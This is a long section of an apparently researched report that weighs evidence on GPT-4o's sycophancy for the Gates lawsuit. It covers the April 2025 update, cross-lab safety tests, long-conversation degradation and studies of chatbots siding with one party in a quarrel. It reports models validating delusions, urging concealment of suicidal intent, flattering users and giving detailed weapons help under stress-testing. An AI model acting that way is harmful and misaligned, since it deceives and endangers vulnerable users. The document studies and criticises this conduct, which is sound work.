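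### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and had issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by April 2025. The update of 24 and 25 April was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic.

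The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users press these buttons as they read, often long before they can know whether the advice was good. A woman who is told by ChatGPT that her suspicions are justified may give a thumbs-up that evening and find out a month later that they were not. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and judged that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked example's terms, the update increased w.

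This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own failure, and the company did not publish measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes. Its two accounts also differ slightly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates to 29 April, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and mentions thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models. The 2 May account presents the thumbs signal as an addition. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, took this to be the first time the company had used such a reward and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly, but neither explains this. The answer would matter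 in court because it affects whether withdrawing the update also ended the use of thumbs ratings in GPT-4o.

OpenAI was less certain about memory. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. Later research by Bhattacharjee and colleagues supports the concern. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The researchers used profiles of invented people and did not test ChatGPT's memory feature, which works in a broadly similar way.

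OpenAI wrote that the April update, besides flattering users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat described widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. These behaviours are very close to what Gates says ChatGPT did to his wife, although OpenAI was describing one version of the model and not any particular user's conversations.

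### What the tests missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI used automated tests that run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. But the A/B test was a nearly circular check on sycophancy, because it measured users' approval and the updated model was too geared toward winning that approval.

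Some expert testers who talked with the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had no pre-release test for it. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the good metrics and went ahead with the release, which it later called "the wrong call".

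The safety tests that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Tests designed for malicious users tend to miss a model that makes a sincere user increasingly certain of something false. Gates alleges a mix of the two, in which a user's beliefs hardened first and harmful requests came later.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT places before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over personality problems even when the metrics were good. It also admitted that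 it had not paid enough attention to how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

These admissions are probably more useful to Gates's negligence claim than the update itself. They indicate that by 2 May 2025 OpenAI knew its model could reinforce anger and doubt, that users brought it intimate problems, and that its tests could miss the fault. They do not establish that the version OpenAI restored had the fault to the same degree.

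### GPT-4o after the rollback

The alleged conversations about the marriage are undated. If some took place between 24 and 29 April, the faulty update may have produced a few of the replies, which would have stayed in the chat if she later returned to it. Those few days would be a small part of the months the account covers.

OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced responses" than the update, which does not mean it was free of sycophancy. The release process for the restored version had not included a sycophancy test. Its training still used several reward signals, which OpenAI says it chooses partly by considering whether users like the replies. The rollback therefore removed an unusually sycophantic version but not the general pressure towards agreement, and measurement is needed to establish how much of the tendency remained.

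The published measurement closest in time comes from June and early July 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, the related GPT-4.1, and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2025) confirmed that ChatGPT ran on these models at the time.

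GPT-4o's sycophancy results in Anthropic's tests are less damning than its reputation. A summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes some sycophancy in all the models, while Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that o3 was an exception. In the worst cases, models pushed back at first but then validated simulated users' apparently delusional beliefs, some of them paranoid. Anthropic saw this most often in GPT-4.1 and its own Claude Opus 4, not in GPT-4o, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* adds that the behaviour was especially noticeable in longer conversations.

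So GPT-4o shared a fault common to chatbots in mid-2025, and these tests do not show that it was the model most likely to feed a delusion. That is a problem for any argument that Cheryl Gates would have been safe with a competing product. It is less of a problem for the claim that GPT-4o was defective, because a fault shared by many products can still be a defect.

According to the summary of Anthropic's report, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were far more likely than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with harmful plans. These three models gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* quotes Anthropic as calling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "more permissive than we would expect".

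These findings support Gates's allegation that ChatGPT's safeguards failed, but they complicate his explanation of why. If GPT-4o would help a simulated user who asked openly for dangerous information, it might have answered questions about poison even without sycophancy, months of conversation, or a story about a threatening husband.

### How the tests differed from ChatGPT

Anthropic's tests were very different from ordinary ChatGPT use. Other AI models played the users, and in one set of tests an automated investigator examined each model 50 times, in conversations of about 100 turns, steering towards whatever looked like bad behaviour. Anthropic then relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, which may have introduced biases. An automated investigator is good at finding what a model can do, but its results do not show how often real users see the same behaviour.

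Both companies also relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run. In ChatGPT, a filter might have blocked a reply that GPT-4o would write, or an account review might have ended the user's access. Some of the misuse tests gave the models permissive system prompts, whereas ChatGPT uses OpenAI's own. OpenAI warned that the exercise put models in deliberately difficult situations and was not directly representative of real-world misbehaviour.

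Anthropic appears to have reached the models through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use them, rather than the ChatGPT application. If so, it tested GPT-4o without ChatGPT's memory feature, and possibly in a different version from the one ordinary users had that month. The tests also lacked ChatGPT's filters, which makes the misuse results look worse than ChatGPT's would have been. Without memory, GPT-4o may have appeared less sycophantic than it was in ChatGPT, since personal details tend to increase inappropriate agreement.

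The simulated requests also differed from those in the complaint. Someone who asks for help with a terrorist attack reveals a harmful purpose, while Cheryl Gates allegedly asked a dual-use question and gave a protective reason for it. A model that complies with the first kind of request will probably comply with the second, but a model that refuses the first might still accept the protective reason and answer the second. The tests are therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4o's trained refusals were weak in the summer of 2025, but they did not test how it responded to a frightened spouse.

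### Removal, return and retirement

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), GPT-5's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 drew objections from many users, some of whom had become attached to a model known for trying to please. In *AI #129*, a newsletter review of GPT-5's launch week, thezvi (2025) already reported GPT-4o's return for paying subscribers. A subscriber could therefore probably have chosen GPT-4o again by 18 August, the second date on which James Gates says he was poisoned, but someone with a free account could not.

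OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to change their habits and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". This preference suggests why the April problem was hard to avoid. Users complained loudly when the model flattered them too much, and some of them complained again when OpenAI replaced it. The preference is not proof of sycophancy, however, because a chatbot can be warm and still contradict people.

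OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing it on a given day. Business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations now continue with newer models. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API at the time, so outside experts could still test a version of it, though not necessarily the one that answered Cheryl Gates.

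## How safety behaviour changes as a conversation grows longer

Gates alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his wife's suspicions over months, so the length of the conversations matters as well as the model used. A chatbot that handles a dangerous question safely at the start of a chat may handle it differently after hundreds of messages. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in August 2025, on the day another family sued the company over their son's death.

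### The Raine suit and OpenAI's concession

Matthew and Maria Raine filed their suit on 26 August 2025 in the San Francisco court where Gates later filed his. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. According to the complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, began to confide in it that autumn, and in December told it that he sometimes found the thought of suicide calming. His parents allege that GPT-4o validated such thoughts, gave him information about methods and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. They blame design choices including persistent memory and "heightened sycophancy".

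Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The sixfold difference does not prove that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, because a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The 377 messages that OpenAI's own systems identified as self-harm content are harder for the company to explain, because the Raines allege that it still did not end the conversations.

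In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post from the same day, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might eventually give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

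OpenAI did not say how many messages make a conversation long, how often the safeguards fail, or which models have the problem. Its example concerns danger to the user, not to someone else. In the post, OpenAI described how it sends conversations to human reviewers when users plan to harm others, but it did not say whether such plans are harder to detect in long conversations. It treated safe behaviour across several chats as a separate problem that it was still researching. It also admitted that its filters sometimes missed harmful content because they rated it as less severe than it was, which can happen in a chat of any length.

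The Raines' account only partly fits OpenAI's example. They allege that ChatGPT answered Adam's first mention of suicide by telling him that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". If that fairly represents the reply, the safeguards were weak at the start. They also allege that ChatGPT later mentioned crisis resources on some occasions but not others. A monthly count of those referrals would show whether they became rarer or were unreliable throughout.

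For Gates, the post is evidence that OpenAI knew about the weakness by late August 2025. It appeared eight days after the second date on which he says he was poisoned, but OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem, so it had probably known for a while. The post is not evidence that Cheryl Gates's conversations were long enough for the weakness to matter. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announces further changes, including one for risks that emerge gradually.

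### More chances to fail, or a less reliable model

A long conversation gives a chatbot more opportunities to fail, even if its behaviour never changes. If it has a 99 per cent chance of handling each risky turn safely, independently of the others, its chance of handling 100 such turns without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The user would therefore have about a 63 per cent chance of receiving at least one harmful reply.

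Degradation means that a chatbot becomes less likely to handle each risky turn safely as the conversation grows longer. If it has a 99 per cent chance of handling each of the first 50 risky turns safely, but only a 95 per cent chance for each of the next 50, its chance of avoiding any failure is 0.99^50 × 0.95^50, or about 5 per cent.

| Risky turns so far | Chance of no failure if reliability stays at 99% | Chance of no failure if it drops to 95% after turn 50 |
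|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 61% | 61% |
| 75 | 47% | 17% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

The average number of harmful replies in 100 risky turns also rises, from one to three. These reliability figures are invented, and real turns are not independent. Each harmful reply or refusal stays in the context window and may make another of the same kind more likely. Failures would then cluster, so for the same average failure rate, more than 37 per cent of conversations would have no failures and some of the others would have several.

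The distinction affects what OpenAI could have found by testing. A developer can measure a steady 1 per cent failure rate by asking many questions in short chats, but would miss a fault that appears only after 50 turns. The remedies also differ. Starting a new chat would remove whatever in the old conversation had made the model less reliable, but it would not help a user who asks another hundred risky questions in a hundred new chats. A high percentage can also mislead if the unit is unclear. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's figure that an updated GPT-5 is more than 95 per cent reliable in longer conversations. If that meant 95 per cent of replies to risky questions were safe, the chance of ten safe replies in a row would be only 60 per cent.

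Researchers can separate the two effects by asking the same model the same question with and without the earlier conversation, or by checking whether the risk of a bad reply per turn rises as a chat goes on. They cannot separate them just by collecting bad replies from late in a long chat.

### One long chat or hundreds of short ones

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ChatGPT had a context window of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,000 English words. GPT-4o's maximum was 128,000 tokens, or more than 90,000 words at the same rate. The ChatGPT application may have allowed less, but a single GPT-4o chat could still hold weeks of messages about a marriage.

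If a user has hundreds of separate chats, linked at most by memory, any degradation caused by a build-up of earlier replies would start over in each one. The user would still have as many chances to receive a bad answer as in one long conversation. The Raine complaint refers to "thousands of chats" without making clear whether these were separate conversations or individual exchanges, and the published record in the Gates case is no clearer.

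*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared a full chat history with a memory profile. The researchers asked 38 students at American colleges to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. Each student had a single continuous conversation with GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and on average sent 90 messages over ten different days. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

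Each model answered with no earlier context, with a student's whole chat history, and with a short profile that a program extracted from that history. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change with each kind of context.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
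| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile increased agreement much more than the full conversation it came from. A user who opens a new chat with memory switched on may therefore not get a fresh opinion. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have had more influence than the personal details. ChatGPT's memory feature uses its own instructions, which the experiment did not reproduce. The Llama result is also less reliable, because the researchers had to exclude 38 per cent of the chat histories after the model answered them with nonsense.

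Sycophancy also rose when the researchers replaced the students' histories with unrelated artificial conversations of the same length. It increased by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Length alone, or having any earlier text, can evidently make some models more agreeable, even if that text has nothing to do with the user.

This experiment measured agreement, not safety. Its conversations resemble ordinary use over two weeks better than most, but they are unlike the ones Gates describes. Much of the students' use concerned coursework and everyday tasks, and the researchers excluded romantic conflicts from the test questions. A history full of complaints about one person could have a larger effect on advice about that person. GPT-4o was not one of the five models tested and only judged their replies.

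### Lost ability

The best-known experiment on multi-turn conversation measured whether models could complete tasks, not whether they were safe. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models, including GPT-4o, 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising. They presented each instruction either all at once or in pieces, one per turn. In one arithmetic problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but only the last piece mentions that some melt.

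Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed on average 39 per cent worse when they received the information in pieces. GPT-4o kept about 58 per cent of its single-turn performance. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts were only 16 per cent worse, while the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved 95 per cent of the original performance, so their wording was not the main problem.

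The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early, and then rely on that answer even after the user had supplied better information. Repeating everything in a final message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 when given the full instruction at once, 59 when given it in pieces, and 77 when a final message repeated all the pieces.

Similarly, if ChatGPT had treated spying as established in the first week of a conversation about a marriage, it might not have corrected the mistake when given an innocent explanation in the third. This is only an analogy, because Laban and Hayashi used tasks in which the user eventually provided all the facts needed for a good answer, and their conversations were much too short to resemble weeks of use. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance had already dropped when the researchers split an instruction into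 two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made no major difference, so the drop came from spreading the information over more than one turn rather than from a steady decline over many turns.

There is some disagreement about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models keep their abilities but misunderstand what the user wants. They report that a method designed to correct this misunderstanding greatly reduced the loss in performance. If they are right, the loss is weak evidence on whether safety training wears off, although misreading a user's purpose is a serious problem when the question is about poison.

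### Agreement under repeated disagreement

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models keep a position when the user keeps objecting. The test, SYCON-Bench, has 500 opening prompts and runs each conversation for five turns. In 100 conversations the model has to defend an assigned side in a debate, in 200 it should challenge a stereotype hidden in the question, and in 200 it should correct a false assumption. The researchers scored 17 models on how long each one kept its position, with a maximum score of five.

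GPT-4o scored 4.67 in the debates, 2.92 on false assumptions and only 1.23 on stereotypes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse in the debates, equally well on false assumptions and much better on stereotypes, with 2.73. GPT-4o typically stopped challenging the stereotype almost at once, so its low score is not evidence that its behaviour worsened over a long conversation. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic raised its stereotype score to 2.97.

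These tests measured agreement, and their five scripted turns bear little resemblance to weeks of use. *FIGS* (2026), a later test of multi-turn sycophancy, criticises SYCON-Bench because the simulated user never offers a valid reason to change position. A model that ignored good evidence would therefore score highly. Judging each reply in isolation can also miss a gradual shift in which the model never openly changes sides. This is a serious limitation for the Gates case, because suspicion of a husband might grow over a conversation without any clear reversal.

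*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used longer and less predictable conversations. Another AI model played a user who was confidently wrong and answered each reply with a new objection, for up to 25 turns. The researchers tested four recent commercial models and three small open ones on 100 questions with false assumptions and 100 with stereotypes. They recorded a collapse only if the model stated the user's false belief as a general truth in its own words. By that strict measure, GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 25 per cent of the false assumptions within five turns and 65 per cent within 25. Gemini 3.1 Pro collapsed on 51 per cent within five turns and 97 per cent within 25.

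The totals are cumulative and cannot fall as a conversation continues, so their rise does not by itself show degradation. A better measure is the risk of collapse among conversations that have not yet collapsed. The next table gives that risk for the false assumptions, calculated from Tang and colleagues' totals.

| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
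| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 34% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 52% | 38% | 33% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 86% | 43% | 25% | 0% |

For every model, the risk was lower after the tenth turn than in turns 6 to 10, and the same was true of the stereotype questions. This pattern fits repeated chances to fail better than a steady loss of reliability. But it does not rule out degradation, because the models may have failed early on the questions where they were weakest, leaving only the ones they handled well. Gemini's risk also rose sharply between the first and second blocks of turns, and its last three figures come from seven or fewer surviving conversations.

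Two other results are relevant to a conversation between a chatbot and a frightened spouse. The model's position weakened in 44 per cent of turns in which the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 22 per cent of turns with plain disagreement. In most of the collapses that the researchers could examine, the model's written reasoning still contained the correct position although its reply conceded the point, so the model had not lost the relevant information during the conversation.

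The experiment measured agreement under constant argument, so it is a poor imitation of weeks of use, in which a user may rarely argue with the chatbot. If ChatGPT agreed with Cheryl Gates's view of her husband from the beginning, she had no reason to argue with it. *SPINE* also did not include GPT-4o.

### Safety in long conversations

Research on delusional beliefs is closer to the allegations. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o and four newer models on messages from Lee, a fictional user who believes reality is a computer simulation. One of the researchers had played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with a version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The team gave each model none of that conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, and then had it answer the same 12 messages, such as one about hiding Lee's beliefs from a psychiatrist. Human raters scored the replies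 from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, which included accepting the delusion and giving advice based on it, and for protective behaviour, such as challenging the belief or suggesting outside help.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.31 and then 0.15. Without the history, it denied having emotions or consciousness, but with the full history, it claimed to be an emerging mind and adopted the name of the chatbot in the transcript.

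This is the strongest experimental support for the idea that a long conversation could make GPT-4o less safe. The messages and the model were the same each time, so the earlier conversation must account for most of the change. But the transcript became more delusional as it grew longer, and the researchers did not test an equally long conversation about harmless subjects. The result therefore applies to a long conversation full of false beliefs, and does not establish that length alone made GPT-4o less safe. The researchers also collected only one reply for each combination of model, message and history.

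The same transcript had the opposite effect on two of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant. They scored higher on safety with more history, apparently because it gave them clearer signs that the user was unwell, and their risk scores stayed low. A long context therefore does not inevitably make a model less safe, which helps Gates if he argues that OpenAI could have designed a safer product. However, both models were released after the events of 2025, so they are weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have done at the time.

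Flattery was a smaller part of GPT-4o's problem than its reputation suggests. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of the user's delusion, and GPT-4o averaged 1.00 for praise and 2.13 for acceptance. Searching Cheryl Gates's chats for praise could therefore miss the more harmful replies.

The conversation in this experiment was long enough to resemble sustained use, but the researchers wrote it within a single month, around one dramatic delusion. Suspicion of a husband is much more ordinary and may be justified. It would give a model fewer signs that something was wrong, so even the safer models might not respond as well to it.

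#### Real conversations and longer histories

In *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues used conversations from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to chatbots. They replayed short passages, usually about 20 messages long, and asked newer models to write the next reply at each point. In a separate test, they added more of the original conversation before each passage. With 350 additional messages (about 175 turns), the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

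The researchers estimated that each additional 100 messages raised the share of replies that encouraged delusions by about 4 percentage points and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about the same amount, after allowing for how often each behaviour had appeared in earlier replies. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping users to cause harm.

These last two results fit poorly with Gates's theory, which involves both behaviours, but they are not strong evidence against him. Moore and colleagues present their main results on length for GPT-5.4, which almost never helped users to cause harm in the standard test, and a change in such rare behaviour is hard to detect. GPT-4o did so in 6.7 per cent of replies in the standard test, with no additional history. The study still gives some reason to doubt that every safeguard weakens together as a conversation grows.

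This safety test resembles long-term use more closely than the others do because its messages came from real users. But each model answered a fixed history, and the user never responded to the new reply. This is an important limitation because a safer answer in week one might have changed the conversation in week two. The researchers also left out memory, so they could not test how one chat affects another.

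The tests may understate the problem in ChatGPT itself. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the selected passages, 50.3 per cent of its new replies showed delusion-related behaviour, compared with 86.2 per cent of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written. Some of that difference was inevitable because the team had chosen passages that contained harmful replies. But ChatGPT's memory, its standing instructions or a different version of GPT-4o may also have contributed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compares chat applications with the developer interface in 20-turn conversations, points out that researchers almost never test the applications people use.

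#### Thirty days and persistent warnings

A conversation can last for weeks without containing much text. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same script, one message a day for 30 days, which began with odd experiences and ended with psychotic ideas. GPT-4o first described the user's state in clinical terms on day 22 and did so consistently from day 25. It first suggested stepping back from the chatbot on day 28. Claude Haiku 4.5 did all of this within the first five days, while four models never described the user's state in clinical terms.

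GPT-4o became more cautious towards the end of the month. The script had also become more alarming, so the change probably reflects the severity of the messages more than the length of the chat. The safety test's dates span weeks, but it has only 30 turns, which many users write in an evening, and a model cannot tell that days have passed between messages unless the text mentions them. The scripted messages also did not respond to the model's replies, so the test excluded the mutual reinforcement that Gates alleges.

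Warnings can persist in a conversation, as mistakes do. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a simulated user who grew attached to a chatbot and began talking about joining it in its world. After the model first recommended professional help, it kept doing so, and by the twelfth turn it was urging the user to call emergency services immediately. An early refusal or warning could therefore have made ChatGPT's later replies to Cheryl Gates safer, and the full chats would show whether it ever gave one.

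The models in that study did much worse when the simulated user concealed a harmful purpose. In one conversation, the user planned to found a cult but described it as a commune or retreat. All the models performed poorly, giving clear instructions even as the plan developed. Nicholls and colleagues note that deliberate pressure over many turns can also weaken a model's refusals. But a dual-use question with a protective reason, like the one Cheryl Gates allegedly asked about a plant, could get a harmful answer even if the model had not become less reliable over time.

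## Experiments on chatbots that hear one side of a quarrel

The chatbot described in the complaint had only one spouse's account of the marriage. ChatGPT could not question James Gates, examine his phone or detect what his wife had left out. A friend of a couple may remember how their last argument started, and a counsellor can ask to see both of them. A chatbot usually has only one person's description, often written when that person is frightened or angry.

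### Why a one-sided account is a hard case

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband keeps turning up wherever she goes and that she is afraid of him. A reply suggesting that she has misread a coincidence could leave her in danger if he is stalking her, while a reply confirming her fear could turn a worry into a firm false belief if he isn't. She might write the same message in either case, so no fixed rule about agreeing or disagreeing will always be right.

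Making chatbots less agreeable would therefore not be enough. Cheng, Yu and colleagues warn in *Social Sycophancy* (2025) that mild advice can also do harm, such as telling someone to breathe or talk to somebody when they ought to leave a toxic relationship. A better reply to the frightened woman would take her fear seriously but leave open whether she is right about her husband. The chatbot could ask what she has seen and tell her how to reach a domestic violence service, which would be useful either way.

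People disagree about how much validation chatbots should give. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), some LGBTQ+ participants valued chatbots that affirmed them, partly because other support was hard to find, while others disliked a "yes man" that never questioned their behaviour. The experts in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) were also divided, and several thought challenging the user becomes more important as a conversation develops. One participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) used ChatGPT's agreement to gain confidence before confronting someone, and would then suggest that the two of them ask the chatbot together.

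Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. A typical fault was agreeing, from the user's account alone, that the other person was in the wrong. Users also objected to Claude's replies more often when the subject was a relationship. Across all subjects, the classifier found sycophancy in 18 per cent of conversations with such objections and 9 per cent of those without. Anthropic was measuring its own product with one of its own models, and the results concern Claude in 2026, not GPT-4o in 2025.

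### How often chatbots take the user's side

To test for one-sided agreement, researchers can give a model the same quarrel twice, once from each person's point of view, and see whether it sides with both. They don't need to know who is right. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had cleared the original poster in each case, and the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the post from the other person's perspective. On average, the 11 models tested told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48 per cent of the conflicts.

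The both-sides test is part of a larger benchmark for social sycophancy, which the researchers define as excessive protection of a user's self-image. The benchmark also measures whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids clear guidance, or accepts the user's framing. On 3,027 general advice questions, the models validated the user in 72 per cent of replies and accepted the framing in 88 per cent, compared with 22 and 60 per cent for human advisers. Another test used 3,777 statements that rest on an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".

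| Result | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells both sides they are not in the wrong | 40% | 22% | 15% | 48% |
| Validates both sides | 69% | 47% | 44% | 60% |
| Accepts both sides' framing | 74% | 81% | 59% | 76% |
| Accepts an unsupported assumption | 84% | 95% | 82% | 86% |

GPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4o to clear both parties of blame but more likely to accept the user's assumptions. If GPT-5 wrote some of the later replies to Cheryl Gates, it might have avoided declaring her right while still building on her suspicions. The test used the November 2024 release of GPT-4o, so that model's results are evidence that the tendency existed before the faulty April 2025 update.

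When the researchers told GPT-4o to be less sycophantic where appropriate, it accepted the user's framing on general advice questions far less often than people do. But it accepted the unsupported assumptions in 98 per cent of cases, more often than without the instruction. The instruction evidently did not help the model recognise when a challenge was called for.

The 48 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high. Wang audited the benchmark in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found that 52 per cent of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewritten story omits the worst thing its narrator did, a model may reasonably clear the narrator. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, which still left substantial sycophancy. Another reason for caution is that sycophancy differs between chat applications and developer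 interfaces, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026).

### What agreement did to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both the models and the people who read their replies. They first compared 11 models with human judgements. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, and they sided with the user in 51 per cent of Reddit conflicts where the forum had blamed the poster. On 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, including deception and illegal acts, the models' average endorsement rate was 47 per cent.

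The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot whose instructions made it either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

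| Outcome on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the average difference between the sycophantic and critical conditions. The live chat had smaller effects, perhaps because people already had settled views about their own quarrels. Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to improve matters, and changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, against 75 per cent in the critical condition.

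Participants also preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the live chat, they trusted it more, rated its replies as better, and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair even when it only repeated their own view. Its replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain why participants became less interested in making peace. Neither a friendly tone nor being told that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right participants felt.

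This study cannot separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism. Reading that she behaved badly may make someone more willing to apologise, so part of the gap between the groups could come from useful criticism rather than harmful flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

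### How far these effects lie from violence

The experiments measured reluctance to apologise, which is very different from wanting to hurt someone, and did not measure hatred, threats or any intention to harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in a 2025 preprint of the same study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that they deliberately chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing participants. An ethical experiment could hardly go further, so direct evidence about violence will have to come from real cases.

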